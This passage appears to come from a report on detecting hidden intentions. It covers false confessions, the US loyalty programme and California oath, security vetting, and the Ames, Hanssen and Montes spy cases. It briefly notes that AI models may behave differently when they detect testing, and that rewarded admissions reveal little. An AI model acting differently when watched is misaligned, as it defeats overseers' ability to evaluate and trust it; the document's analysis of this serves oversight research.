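An obvious objection is that anyone can brush a key without noticing, and that confessing to it has few consequences. Later experiments addressed some of this. Kassin and colleagues describe studies that found the same effect when students faced a financial penalty, and others in which innocent students confessed to deliberate cheating. In another experiment, researchers showed participants a doctored video in which they appeared to steal money in a gambling game. All confessed, and most came to believe they had done it. A 2023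 analysis of the combined experiments found that false evidence nearly tripled the odds of a false confession compared with direct questioning. Experimenters cannot ethically accuse volunteers of murder, so the evidence that people falsely confess to serious crimes has to come from real cases like Reilly's.

### How much a confession proves

A confession is evidence of guilt only to the extent that guilty people are more likely than innocent people to confess. In a 2005 experiment, Melissa Russano and colleagues measured both rates. They told students to solve certain problems alone, then had an accomplice ask some of them for help, so that the researchers knew who had broken the rule. An experimenter accused each student of cheating and asked for a signed confession. In some sessions he offered sympathetic excuses, promised leniency, or did both.

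| How the experimenter asked | Guilty who confessed | Innocent who confessed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither tactic | 46% | 6% | 7.7 |
| Promise of leniency | 72% | 14% | 5.1 |
| Sympathetic excuses | 81% | 18% | 4.5 |
| Both | 87% | 43% | 2.0 |

The ratio is the factor by which a confession multiplies the odds that the student is guilty. Extra pressure produced more true confessions, but it increased false ones by a larger factor, so each confession was weaker evidence of guilt.

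Chinese and North Korean interrogators used harsher methods during the Korean War, when they tried to make 78 captured American airmen confess to dropping biological weapons. Hinkle and Wolff report that the interrogators beat them, kept some in water-soaked holes in the ground, and staged mock executions. Thirty-eight confessed to something they knew to be untrue. If about half of innocent men confess under such treatment, a confession would only about double the odds of guilt, even if every guilty man confessed. A 1 percent probability of guilt would rise to about 2 percent.

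In Soviet prisons, guilty and innocent people must have been about equally likely to confess, because nearly everyone did. A questioner who punishes every answer but one eventually hears that answer from both groups, and learns almost nothing from it about what they were thinking. The same would be true if an AI model admitted to misconduct because its questioner rewarded admissions. Holding out under pressure doesn't prove innocence either. Among the airmen, resistance had no clear relation to the amount of brutality, and seemed to depend on personal values, character and circumstances.

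### Details that investigators can check

Some confessions include details that police can check. A suspect who leads them to a hidden weapon has shown that he knows something about the crime, even if they frightened him into talking. His knowledge is evidence for the same reason that recognising the true hiding place is evidence in Lykken's concealed information test. Real spies also confess under pressure, and if police find the codebook where the prisoner said it was, they no longer need to rely on his word.

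Details in a confession help confirm it only if they did not come from the questioner. Kassin and colleagues warn that police often pass on facts about a crime during an interrogation, and so obtain detailed and accurate confessions from people who were never there. They recommend recording every interview in full so that a court can see who mentioned a fact first. The best evidence is a fact the police did not know at the time and could verify afterwards.

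Investigators can also test whether a person would confess to anything. David MacKenzie confessed to killing two elderly women, and then to other crimes he could not have committed, including a murder that someone had invented to test him. An appeal court overturned his convictions for the two killings, partly because his other confessions made him impossible to believe.

A confession of intent is harder to check, because a person can intend harm without leaving a trace. The Dewey Commission could test Holtzman's confession because it included a journey, a meeting and a hotel, but nobody could have verified or refuted a bare statement that he wanted Stalin dead.

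## Loyalty boards and oaths in the United States, 1947 to 1956

Under its loyalty programme, the US government looked for employees' hidden intentions in the groups they had joined, the people they associated with and the opinions they had expressed. The government could dismiss employees without a confession.

President Harry Truman created the programme on March 21, 1947, by signing Executive Order 9835. He had good reason to think that Soviet intelligence had recruited American officials. In the autumn of 1945 Igor Gouzenko, a code clerk at the Soviet embassy in Ottawa, defected and revealed that Soviet agents had penetrated the atomic bomb project. A few weeks later Elizabeth Bentley, an American who had helped run Soviet agents, told the FBI about spies in the State Department, the Treasury and the White House. Truman also had political reasons. Republicans had won control of Congress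 in 1946, partly by accusing Democrats of ignoring Communists. Benson and Warner (1996) write in *Venona*, a volume of NSA and CIA documents, that Truman hoped to deter Republicans from passing a harsher law.

### How the boards worked

The programme covered more than two million civilian employees and all applicants. Agencies sent the names of all their staff to the FBI, which checked them against its files. Under *Executive Order 9835* (Teaching American History), investigators vetting applicants also consulted police and military records, the files of the House Committee on Un-American Activities, schools, former employers and references.

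Unfavourable information led to a full field investigation, in which agents questioned people who knew the employee. Doing this for everyone would have been expensive. In *Security Requirements for Government Employment*, Lay (1954) forwarded a report in which the Civil Service Commission, the agency that oversaw government hiring, put the cost of a simple check at about $5 and a full field investigation at about $230.

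The FBI could act on an allegation without believing it. Truman said in a 1952 statement (Truman Library, 1952) that full investigations followed from allegations "whether or not true" and associations "however innocent". He was explaining why he would not release the names of people under investigation, most of whom the boards had cleared.

If an agency brought charges, a loyalty board of at least three of its own officials heard the case. *The Federal Loyalty Program* (Rackow, 1961) counts about 150 of these boards. The employee could bring a lawyer and witnesses, and could appeal to the head of the agency and then to a central Loyalty Review Board for an advisory opinion. But the FBI could keep its informants' names secret, often even from the board. When a review panel could not agree about the economist Isador Lubin, it asked to question a longstanding informant. The FBI refused and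 would tell the panel nothing about her, according to the New England Historical Society.

Dorothy Bailey, who worked for the US Employment Service, lost her job without learning who had accused her. At her hearing an official asked whether she had ever written to the Red Cross about its practice of segregating blood from black and white donors. Her view could bear on her loyalty only because Communists also opposed segregation. In 1950 an appeals court upheld her dismissal, ruling that the president could remove anyone "of whose loyalty he is not completely convinced". The Supreme Court split evenly, which left the ruling in place.

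### Membership as a stand-in for intention

Under Truman's order, loyalty boards had to decide whether there were "reasonable grounds" to believe that an employee was disloyal. They could consider conduct such as espionage, sabotage and leaking secrets. They could also consider whether the employee belonged to, or had a "sympathetic association" with, any group that the attorney general had designated as totalitarian, fascist, communist or subversive. An agency with proof of espionage could go to a prosecutor, so the evidence before the boards tended to concern associations and opinions.

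The attorney general listed groups as subversive without giving them notice or a hearing. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Joint Anti-Fascist Refugee Committee v. McGrath* (1951), three of them won the right to contest their designation. Rackow points out that an accused employee still could not contest a group's designation. In his *Statement by the President on the Government's Employee Loyalty Program*, reproduced by Teaching American History, Truman denied that members of listed groups would automatically lose their jobs.

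Benson and Warner cite an estimate that the American Communist Party had between 50,000 and 75,000 members just before the war. More than 300 Americans assisted Soviet espionage, according to a summary of a later history on Barnes & Noble. Even if all 300 had been party members, only about one member in 170 to 250 would have been helping Soviet spies, compared with roughly one person in 440,000 in the whole population of about 132 million. On these rough figures, party membership could make someone about 2,000 times more likely than the average American to be helping Soviet spies, but the chance would still be below 1 percent. Many of the listed groups also had non-Communist members, so belonging to one of those was even weaker evidence.

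### A lower threshold and a wider search

*Executive Order 10241* (Truman, 1951) allowed dismissal for "reasonable doubt" about an employee's loyalty, where the earlier standard had required "reasonable grounds" for believing that he was disloyal. The lower threshold put more loyal employees at risk of dismissal, along with disloyal ones. Kutler (1986), in *Executive Orders 9835 and 10450*, argues that the change effectively made accused employees prove their loyalty. This is hard to do because an innocent person has no document showing that he never intended harm.

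John Service, a diplomat who had worked in China during the war, passed State Department loyalty reviews in 1945, 1946, 1947 and 1949. In December 1951 the Loyalty Review Board found a reasonable doubt about his loyalty under the new standard, and the secretary of state dismissed him. A different board made this decision, so the new wording may not fully explain the change in outcome. The Supreme Court overturned the dismissal in 1957 because the department had broken its own rules.

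In April 1953 President Dwight Eisenhower replaced Truman's order with Executive Order 10450, which later became a foundation of the security clearance system. Agencies now had to decide whether employing someone was "clearly consistent with the interests of national security". The grounds for dismissal included heavy drinking, drug addiction, mental disorder, dishonesty and "sexual perversion", as well as anything that might expose a person to pressure. The Civil Service Commission called this a change from a "loyalty concept" to a "security concept".

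A loyal employee could therefore still fail the screening. *Hunt for Reds in U.S. Employ* (Harkness and Harkness, 1956), by two journalists who defended the programme, gives the example of a loyal Defense Department employee who talks too freely after a third martini. Investigators were now looking for weaknesses that somebody else might exploit, as well as for hidden goals.

Officials used "sexual perversion" to mean homosexuality. Harkness and Harkness report that the government had dismissed 788 gay employees, or let them resign, since the new programme began. According to OutHistory's *President Eisenhower issues Executive Order 10450*, the government investigated and fired many thousands over the next two decades. The Civil Service Commission changed the policy in 1975, according to EBSCO. Officials argued that foreign agents could blackmail gay employees, but the threat of dismissal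 made that blackmail much more effective.

The best argument for the wider search was the case of Joseph Petersen, a codebreaker at the NSA. He had passed his loyalty check under Truman, but the NSA reviewed him again after receiving allegations about his private life. It also noticed that secret documents were missing, which gave the FBI a specific incident to investigate. Agents found the documents in his apartment. Petersen had been passing information to officials of the Netherlands, an American ally, and a judge sentenced him to seven years in prison. The second check uncovered a real breach, but one success doesn't justify dismissing hundreds of people for being gay.

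### How many people lost their jobs

Time's *Some Were Disloyal* reports an early count that Attorney General Tom Clark gave before he left office in 1949. He said that 2,110,521 employees were loyal beyond question, although most had been cleared only by a file check that found nothing against them. The FBI had to investigate another 6,344, of whom 883 resigned and 44 merely shared a name with a suspect. Boards had ruled on 1,092 cases and found 59 people disloyal, about 5 percent.

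Later totals look inconsistent because they cover different periods and count different things. Histories often give just over 300 dismissals for Truman's programme. The Harvard Crimson's *The Eisenhower Administration* (1956) counts suspensions, which did not always end in dismissal, and includes agencies with separate powers to remove people. From May 1953 the Civil Service Commission counted everyone who left with unfavourable information on file, whatever it concerned. Today in Civil Liberties History's *Civil Service Reports on Impact of Federal Loyalty Program* gives one of the Commission's later totals. The largest estimate, in Kutler and in the Truman Library's *Truman's Loyalty Program*, combines Truman's and Eisenhower's programmes.

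| Period | Number | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1947 to 1949 at the latest | 59 | Employees whom boards judged disloyal | Time |
| Truman's programme | Just over 300 | Dismissals | Common figure in histories |
| 1947 to 1952 | 414 | Suspensions under loyalty and security rules | The Harvard Crimson |
| May to December 1953 | 2,486 | 1,086 removals and 1,400 resignations, for any listed reason | Lay |
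| May 1953 to June 1954 | 6,926 | The same kinds of departure | Rackow |
| From May 1953, reported by 1955 | 8,008 | "Security risks", including 5,912 unrelated to loyalty | Today in Civil Liberties History |
| 1947 to 1956 | 2,700 and 12,000 | Estimated dismissals and resignations | Kutler |

The Eisenhower administration encouraged people to misread its totals. Attorney General Herbert Brownell cited 1,456 departures while promising an end to Communist infiltration. But fewer than 500 of the 2,486 people who had left by the end of 1953 had information about subversion in their files. The Civil Service Commission was unsure whether a drunken animal attendant at the National Zoo counted as a security risk. It reported 117 security cases at the State Department, 43 of them subversive, while the department reported 590, 11 of them subversive. An Air Force security officer told reporters he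 would bet that as many as 95 percent of his service's "risk" dismissals were ordinary cases of unsuitability.

The number of resignations doesn't show how many disloyal people the programme drove out. A spy might resign before investigators looked more closely, but an innocent employee might also resign rather than go unpaid while fighting charges. Only 33 of the 1,086 people agencies removed in 1953 had a hearing. Kutler writes that the Civil Service Commission acknowledged in 1954 that its investigations had found no Communists. Rackow describes less definite testimony, in which the commission's chairman said he did not know whether any of those who had left were Communists.

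### What the decrypts revealed

While the boards met, army codebreakers were secretly gathering better evidence. *Venona* (Haynes and Klehr, 1999) traces the project to 1943, when Colonel Carter Clarke wanted to read Soviet telegrams because he suspected that Stalin might make a separate peace with Germany. The codebreakers eventually read parts of more than 2,900 messages sent between 1940 and 1948. The government began releasing them in 1995.

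A Soviet clerk used a codebook to turn words into groups of digits, then added random digits from a page meant to be used only once. Nobody without a copy of that page could read the message. But in early 1942 Soviet printers duplicated more than 35,000 of these pages. If two messages used the same page, an analyst could subtract one from the other. The random digits cancelled out, leaving a pattern from which the analyst could work back to the codes.

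The decrypts exposed spies whom the loyalty programme had missed. Judith Coplon, a Justice Department analyst, had worked for Soviet intelligence since 1944. The FBI identified her from decrypted messages in December 1948 and arrested her three months later. William Weisband worked in the army's codebreaking unit and told the Soviets about its progress. Investigators found him in 1950 after a decrypted message led them to another agent, who named him.

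The boards can't fairly be blamed for missing every spy in the telegrams. Alger Hiss and Harry Dexter White, the most famous officials whom analysts matched to cover names, had left their departments before the programme began. Wartime screening had also removed at least one notable spy. In 1945 the army dismissed Julius Rosenberg from a civilian job because he had been a member of the Communist Party, without realising that he was running a spy ring.

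The decrypts can't establish the boards' overall accuracy. In a chapter published by FAS, the historian Athan Theoharis notes that analysts deciphered only a "tiny fraction" of the intercepted messages and that some identifications are unreliable. An internal NSA history (1995) warned that being named in the messages was not certain proof of wrongdoing. The boards may also have removed spies who never appeared in a readable message.

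Historians who defend the programme's purpose are right that the spying was real. William Crowell, a senior NSA official, wrote in the foreword to Benson and Warner's volume that the telegrams left no doubt that the spying happened, and that Soviet intelligence could count on help from the American Communist Party. The government therefore had a reasonable case for keeping party members away from secrets, even though most of them were not spies. Haynes and Klehr also claim that the decrypted telegrams helped persuade Truman to start the programme, according to The Nation's *Cables Coming in From the Cold*, which disputes the claim. The timing weakens their claim, since the codebreakers first circulated a report on the spies in the summer of 1947, after Truman had signed his order. Benson and Warner found no definitive evidence that anyone told him about the project.

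### The California oath

Loyalty oaths were cheaper than investigations, but they worked only if disloyal people refused to lie. Congress had tried one in 1778, during the Revolutionary War. Rackow notes that it failed because the traitors of the time had taken it.

In 1949 the regents who governed the University of California required employees to swear that they did not belong to the Communist Party. David Gardner's *The California Oath Controversy* (1967) describes the dispute that followed. Most of the faculty eventually signed, but in August 1950 the regents voted 12 to 10 to dismiss 31 who refused. A faculty committee had recommended keeping them, and the regents did not accuse any of them of being a Communist.

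The psychologist Edward Tolman led the professors who refused to sign the University of California's loyalty oath. The historian Ernst Kantorowicz, who had fought against left-wing revolutionaries in Germany after the First World War, also refused. He believed the regents were violating the university's independence. In 1952 the California Supreme Court ordered the university to reinstate the dismissed professors because state law did not allow the university to impose its own oath. The professors still had to sign the state's loyalty oath.

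The California oath could catch a Communist who was honest enough to refuse it, but a secret agent could sign it, since he was already lying about much more. As a test for hidden goals, the oath therefore favored people willing to lie over those who objected openly.

### What a loyal display conceals

The economist Timur Kuran uses the term preference falsification for misrepresenting one's views because of social pressure. Loyalty investigations gave federal employees a strong reason to do this. *Security Measures and Freedom of Thought* (1952), by the psychologists Marie Jahoda and Stuart Cook, describes government workers who had become wary of talking about politics or joining groups. The study was small, so it doesn't show how common such wariness was.

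In *Now Out of Never* (1991), Kuran used a simple model to explain why even people hiding their views can misjudge how many others share them. Ten people dislike a government, but they differ in how many others must protest before they will. One will protest alone. Two need to see 20 percent of the group protesting, and the other seven need 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 and 100 percent. The first person protests, but 10 percent is not enough for anyone else to join. If one of the two who needed 20 percent becomes slightly braver and needs only 10, he joins, which brings in the next person, and so on until nine of the ten are protesting. The government looks equally secure in both cases until the protests spread.

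Ronald Wintrobe, another economist, described the ruler's side of the problem in *The Political Economy of Dictatorship* (1998). If a ruler punishes disloyalty, his subjects have more reason to hide it. Supporters and enemies both praise him, so he can't tell how much support he has. That makes him insecure, and he may punish people for smaller signs of dissent, which gives them even more to hide. Wintrobe argues that rulers also try to buy loyalty by giving supporters more than they could expect from anyone else.

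Voters could oppose Truman and Eisenhower by secret ballot, but a government employee who feared a loyalty board would still avoid saying anything that might draw its attention. AI developers face a related difficulty when a model behaves differently in response to signs that it is being tested.

Researchers can use a list experiment to estimate how many people are hiding their views. They give one random group a list of harmless statements and ask how many, but not which, each person agrees with. A second group gets the same list plus a sensitive statement. If the first group agrees with 1.5 statements on average and the second with 2.1, about 60 percent of people agree with the sensitive one.

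Carter, Carter and Schick (2024) used list experiments in *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?* About 90 percent of respondents said they supported the Chinese Communist Party when asked directly. The list experiments put support between 50 and 70 percent, and some people may still have been too afraid to answer honestly. The gap was smaller in a similar study in Russia, *Is Putin's Popularity Real?* (2017), which found that direct questions overstated support for the president by less than 10 percentage points.

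People answer these questions more frankly because their answers don't reveal what any individual believes. A government could use the method to estimate how many of its employees were disloyal, but a loyalty board needed to know which ones.

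## Security clearance vetting and the spies who passed, 1953 to 2026

The US government decides whether an individual applicant may read secret files through its security clearance system, which grew out of Eisenhower's 1953 order. In 1988 the Supreme Court described a clearance as an attempt to predict how someone will behave, not a judgment of their character.

### From questionnaire to decision

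People can apply for a clearance only when an agency or contractor sponsors them for a job that needs one. They then fill in Standard Form 86, a questionnaire of more than 100 pages. It asks where they have lived and worked, usually over the past ten years, and who knew them there. It also asks about foreign relatives, travel, debts, arrests, drug use, drinking and some kinds of mental illness. Lying on the form is a federal crime.

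Investigators run the applicant's fingerprints through FBI files and check the applicant's answers against credit reports, court records and other agencies' files. This may be enough for a Secret clearance. For Top Secret, an investigator also interviews the applicant and questions colleagues, neighbours and any former spouse. Some intelligence agencies add a polygraph test.

The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) does most of this work. Its acting director at the time reported about 426,400 Secret-level and 142,800 Top Secret investigations in the 2025 fiscal year (Overbaugh, 2026, *An Update on DoD's Struggling Background Check System*). Alissa Czyz of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, told a U.S. House hearing in February 2026 that a Top Secret clearance took more than 200 days.

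The investigators send the file to an adjudicator, who decides the case by weighing it under thirteen guidelines. One covers allegiance to the United States. The others cover foreign influence, foreign preference, sexual behaviour, personal conduct, money, alcohol, drugs, psychological conditions, crime, the handling of protected information, outside activities and the misuse of computers. Since 1995 agencies have not been allowed to refuse people a clearance simply for being gay.

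Each guideline lists facts that count against an applicant and facts that excuse him. Suppose a man owes $40,000. If he borrowed the money to pay for a child's treatment and is repaying it on schedule, the adjudicator may well discount it. If he gambled it away and left the debt off the form, it counts against him twice, as a money problem and as dishonesty. The rules then require the adjudicator to consider the "whole person": how serious and how recent the conduct was, how old the applicant was, why he did it, whether he has changed, and whether anyone could use it to pressure him. Any remaining doubt counts against the applicant.

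Most of the security clearance guidelines use an applicant's past conduct to predict future conduct. Someone who has mishandled secrets before may do so again, and someone who lies about his debts may lie about other things. The foreign influence guideline works differently. An applicant's brother in a hostile country matters because a foreign government could threaten the brother, not because he is evidence of what the applicant wants.

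Only a few parts of the process are meant to assess intentions directly. Applicants must state on the form whether they have ever belonged to a group dedicated to terrorism or to overthrowing the government by force. Investigators ask an applicant's acquaintances whether they have any reason to doubt his loyalty, and polygraph examiners ask him about espionage. The question on the form has the same weakness as the California oath, since a spy will answer no. The interviews are limited because acquaintances know only what the spy has let them see.

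### Aldrich Ames

When Aldrich Ames joined the CIA in 1962, its investigators correctly found that he was not a spy. In April 1985, when he was in debt, going through a divorce and working in counterintelligence against the Soviets, he offered to spy for the Soviet Union and asked for $50,000. In June he named nearly all of the CIA's important agents in the Soviet Union, and the Soviet authorities executed about ten of them.

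Ames took polygraph tests in 1986 and 1991, while he was spying, and passed both. Before the first, he asked his Soviet handlers for advice, and they told him to get a good night's sleep and relax. He reacted slightly when the examiner asked whether a foreign service had ever approached him. Ames said that the possibility worried anyone in his line of work, and the examiner accepted this. In 1991 the examiners did not have the financial information that other CIA officers had started to collect on him.

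The CIA had many other reasons to investigate Ames. He drank heavily, had once left a briefcase of secret papers on the New York subway, and often failed to report his meetings with Soviet officials. In 1989 he paid $540,000 in cash for a house, on a salary of less than $70,000, and a colleague reported his sudden wealth that year. Ames had told people that his wife's family in Colombia was rich, and the CIA's inquiries there seemed to confirm it. The Moscow Times' *Ames Case* reported that the Senate Intelligence Committee's inquiry found a bureaucracy "excessively tolerant" of serious misconduct.

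A small CIA team caught Ames by listing the people who had known about the dead agents and examining the finances of those who looked most suspicious. In August 1992 Sandy Grimes, a member of the team, noticed that in 1985 Ames had repeatedly deposited thousands of dollars just after having lunch with a Soviet diplomat. The FBI then searched his rubbish and tapped his telephone. Investigators eventually found more than $1.3 million that he could not explain.

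FBI agents arrested Ames outside his home in Arlington, Virginia, on February 21, 1994, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *An Assessment of the Aldrich H. Ames Espionage Case* (1994). He had been spying for almost nine years. The search that found him was much closer to a specific-incident test than to screening, because the team knew that someone had betrayed particular agents and could work out who had been in a position to do it. The search still took years, partly because the CIA gave it a low priority for much of that time.

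### Robert Hanssen

Robert Hanssen joined the FBI in 1976 and began selling secrets to the Soviets three years later. He stopped and restarted twice, and was still spying in 2001. For much of that time he worked in counterintelligence, so he could read the FBI's files on how it looked for spies in its ranks.

The FBI never gave Robert Hanssen a polygraph test. In 25 years he went through one financial background investigation, while Moscow paid him $600,000 in cash and diamonds (Deseret News, *FBI faulted for not detecting spy earlier*). An inquiry by the Justice Department's inspector general found that the FBI also never made him file a financial disclosure statement (Los Angeles Times, 2003).

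In 1990 Hanssen's brother-in-law, also an FBI agent, told a supervisor that there was unexplained cash in Hanssen's house and that Hanssen might be spying. The FBI did not follow up. In August 1991 Hanssen bought a Mercedes for a stripper and registered it in her name at his own address. Time pointed out that anyone searching a commercial vehicle database could have found the registration. He later broke into a colleague's computer, and his superiors believed him when he said he had only wanted to show how insecure it was.

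After Hanssen's arrest, the FBI's director, Louis Freeh, pressed for an outside review. William Webster, who had run both the FBI and the CIA, led the resulting Commission for the Review of FBI Security Programs, which published *A Review of FBI Security Programs* in 2002. According to Fox News, Hanssen told the commission's investigators that only a complete investigation of his finances and bank deposits could have exposed him. The Ames case supports his claim, though a convicted spy is hardly a neutral judge of the people who failed to catch him.

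By the late 1990s, while Hanssen was still free, the FBI knew it had a spy to find and had settled on an innocent man, the CIA officer Brian Kelley. Kelley passed a polygraph test. The FBI then sent a man with a foreign accent to his door to warn him that he was about to be caught and should escape. Kelley reported the visit the next day. Investigators took all of this as a sign of how disciplined a spy he was, so the tests could not have cleared him whatever the result. The CIA kept him on leave for well over a year.

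The FBI finally identified Hanssen by paying a former Russian intelligence officer about $7 million for material from the Soviet file on a spy. The Russians did not know the spy's name, but the material included a recording of his voice and a plastic bag with his fingerprints on it. FBI agents who expected to hear Kelley on the recording recognised Hanssen instead. The FBI arrested him in February 2001, just after he left a package of secrets under a footbridge in a Virginia park.

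### Ana Montes

Ana Montes, unlike the other two, was already a spy when she applied. In 1984 she was a clerk at the Justice Department and a part-time graduate student, and was furious about US support for the rebels fighting Nicaragua's left-wing government. A fellow student introduced her to Cuban intelligence officers. In the spring of 1985 she travelled secretly to Cuba, where she had training in defeating a polygraph, and that September she started work at the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA). She became its senior analyst on Cuba.

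Her background investigation did not stop her, and she passed a polygraph test in 1994. Her records contained almost none of the warning signs listed in the guidelines, since she lived modestly, had no serious debts and took little from the Cubans beyond her expenses. She seldom removed documents from the office, and instead memorised them and typed up the contents at home.

There were a few warnings about Ana Montes. People who knew her before 1985 had heard her denounce American policy in Central America, but many loyal Americans denounced it too. In 1996 a colleague became uneasy about her behaviour during a crisis with Cuba and told Scott Carmichael, a DIA investigator. Carmichael interviewed her but had no proof of wrongdoing, and he dropped the matter.

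Four years later he learned that the FBI was looking for an unidentified Cuban agent in the government. The FBI had a few clues, including that the agent had apparently visited the US naval base at Guantánamo Bay in July 1996. Carmichael searched the DIA's records for people who had made that trip and found Montes. FBI agents secretly searched her flat and copied her messages with the Cubans from her laptop. They arrested her on September 21, 2001, because the DIA was about to give her access to plans for the war in Afghanistan. The DoD Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Actions Taken to Deter, Detect and Investigate the Espionage* (2005) remained secret for years, and the published version is heavily redacted.

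In all three cases, investigators found the spy by looking for someone who fitted known facts, such as the dead agents, the voice on a tape or the trip to Guantánamo. Vetting supplied some of the records they searched but had not identified the suspect.

### When spies turned

Katherine Herbig has spent years counting such cases for the Defense Department's centre for personnel security research. The centre started a database of American spies in 1987, drawing mostly on newspapers, court papers and other open sources. *Espionage Against the United States by American Citizens 1947-2001* (Herbig and Wiskoff, 2002) analysed 150 people, and *Changes in Espionage by Americans* (Herbig, 2008) covered 173. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) covered 209, but it also includes people who leaked secrets to the press, broke export laws or stole trade secrets,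 so the three totals do not measure a simple rise in spying.

Most known American spies, like Ames and Hanssen, began spying after an employer had already trusted them. Only a small minority took a job in order to spy. Besides Montes, they include Larry Wu-tai Chin, who worked for Chinese intelligence during three decades as a translator for the US government, and Karl Koecher, a Czechoslovak intelligence officer who got work at the CIA. Chinese officers also paid Glenn Shriver $70,000 to apply for jobs at the State Department and the CIA, but neither hired him. He pleaded guilty in 2010 after lying about his contacts during the CIA's screening. Vetting at entry can work against someone like Shriver because the intention to spy, and some evidence of it, already exist when the investigator is looking.

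Money has been the most familiar motive, particularly among people who began spying in the 1980s. Others have spied because they resented an employer, wanted to please a friend or lover, or liked excitement, and many had more than one reason. Divided loyalties, meaning attachment to another country or cause, have become more important since 1990. Secrecy News, summarising Herbig's 2008 study, noted that 65 percent of American spies were still native-born. Some had also had a crisis shortly before they started, such as a divorce, a bereavement or a setback at work. Ames's debts and divorce fit this pattern, unlike Montes's politics.

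A single check at entry therefore can't find an intention that the person doesn't yet have, however good the investigators are. The usual remedy was to repeat the investigation, every five years for Top Secret clearances and every ten for Secret. If people turn at random moments between checks, the next check comes on average two and a half years later for Top Secret holders and five years later for Secret holders. Both delays are much longer than the two months or so that Ames needed to betray most of the CIA's Soviet agents.

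### The spies nobody caught

Herbig's database includes only spies who were discovered, and they may differ from those who were not. In a hypothetical group of 100 spies, 50 spend money wildly and 50 live quietly. If investigators catch 40 of the big spenders and 10 of the quiet ones, big spenders will make up 80 percent of the spies in the database, although they are only half of all the spies. An agency that studies the database will conclude that it should look harder at money. It will then catch even more big spenders, and the next edition of the database will seem to confirm that conclusion.

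FBI stings have a similar effect. Many would-be spies offer secrets to a foreign embassy and are soon dealing with an undercover FBI agent. They appear in the records because their carelessness made them easy to catch. Spies whom a foreign service recruits quietly and handles well are much harder to count. Defectors and captured files occasionally reveal some of them, as the Venona decrypts did for the 1940s, but there is no reason to expect these cases to be representative.

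The database also leaves out loyal employees, so it can't show on its own how well any warning sign separates them from spies. Many people get divorced or fall into debt, and very few of them are spies.

### Continuous vetting

The government has largely replaced the five- and ten-year reinvestigations with continuous vetting. Computers regularly compare the names of enrolled staff with criminal, terrorism and financial databases and with public records. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 and Continuous Vetting* describes what follows a match. DCSA first checks whether the alert is valid and serious enough to pursue. If it is, investigators gather the facts and adjudicators decide whether the person keeps his clearance. They often help him fix the problem, such as a debt, before it gets worse.

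By October 2021 the Department of War, then called the Department of Defense, had enrolled everyone in its workforce who held a clearance, about 3.6 million people. The rest of the government followed, and GAO's *Federal Workforce* relays official reports that all staff in national security positions are now enrolled. Agencies are adding people in "public trust" jobs, whose misconduct could do harm but not to national security. Officials had expected to finish enrolling them by October 2025. The figures below show progress by summer 2026. They come from the *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) and its supplemental metrics, both from the Performance Accountability Council, the group of senior officials who run the reform.

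| Measure | Earlier figure | April to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the whole vetted workforce enrolled | 72% (July to September 2025) | 78% |
| Share of public trust staff enrolled | 27% (July to September 2025) | 54% |
| Old-style reinvestigations scheduled in the quarter | 7,716 (January to March 2025) | 73 |
| Alerts awaiting a follow-up investigation | 9,000 (start of the quarter) | 27,000 (end of the quarter) |

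DCSA stopped offering the old reinvestigations at the end of June 2026, with a few exceptions. It has also widened its sources, announcing in February that it was enrolling more contractor staff in Rap Back, an FBI service that notifies an employer when the police take the fingerprints of someone it has already vetted (DCSA, 2026).

The growing backlog affects loyal people too. In September 2026, ExecutiveGov reported contractors' complaints that some employees can't move to a new post while an alert is unresolved. About 948,000 contractor staff were enrolled by then, roughly a quarter of the total.

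Continuous vetting finds things sooner. In one early case, a court issued a warrant for a clearance holder on charges including attempted murder, and the system raised an alert the next day. The authorities arrested him and revoked his clearance, according to FEDmanager's *Continuous Vetting For All DOD Security Clearance Holders In New DCSA Program*. Under the old rules, his employer might not have known for years. But this was a violent crime the police already knew about. The system might also have flagged Ames, since banks had reported some of his large cash transactions to the Treasury, but it would probably have found nothing to flag on Montes.

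Nobody has published evidence that the system catches people with hidden goals. The Performance Accountability Council counts alerts, and separates those with new information from those that repeat what the employee or somebody else had already reported. Its measures do not include the number of clearances suspended or revoked because of an alert, or the number of spies found. In the same quarter, the council rated its own progress on managing risk as "Poor" because improvements to continuous vetting were running late. Those improvements depend on a new computer system that the Defense Department had planned to finish in 2019. Czyz told the House hearing that it would not be finished until at least 2027 and would cost about $4.6 billion, including the upkeep of the old systems.

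Independent auditors have not measured the vetting system's sensitivity or its false positive rate, and an outsider who tried would have very poor data to start from. GAO's *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025) examined records from seven agencies for the spring of 2024 and found 86 percent of the data on continuous vetting inaccurate or incomplete. That figure describes the quality of the government's records, not the share of alerts that were wrong.

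Some of the most useful information never enters a database that computers could check. Jack Teixeira, a young airman in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, received a Top Secret clearance in 2021, the same year the department finished enrolling its cleared staff. He soon began posting secret documents in an online chat group to impress his friends. Several times in 2022 and early 2023, supervisors caught him viewing or taking notes on intelligence he did not need. They told him to stop, and some deliberately kept the full story from security officials. The FBI arrested him in April 2023, after the documents spread across the internet.

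## The 2003 National Research Council review and its aftermath

Aldrich Ames and Ana Montes both passed polygraph tests while they were spying, but US agencies kept adding the test to their background checks. In 1999 the Department of Energy (DOE), which owns the country's nuclear weapons laboratories, began using it to look for spies among its scientists. Many of the scientists objected, and Congress asked for an independent review. More than twenty years later, that review is still the most thorough public study of the polygraph as a way to screen employees.

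### The Wen Ho Lee case

Critics had complained for years that DOE was careless about foreign spies. The Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*, a briefing for members of Congress, says the issue became urgent in 1998, when intelligence suggested that China had stolen nuclear weapons secrets from the laboratories. Suspicion fell on Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwan-born American who worked at the Los Alamos laboratory in New Mexico.

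Stroh (2000), in *Are polygraph tests lying to us?*, recounts that Lee passed a test DOE gave him in 1998, and that an FBI expert later concluded from the same results that he had lied. Lee spent nine months in jail before pleading guilty to one felony, for mishandling secret data. Prosecutors dropped 58 other charges and never showed that he had given anything to China.

The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), the review that Congress had requested, reports that a 1999 law required the Department of Energy to polygraph about 1,300 employees in sensitive posts and that Congress added several thousand more a year later. Examiners used a comparison question format called the Test of Espionage and Sabotage.

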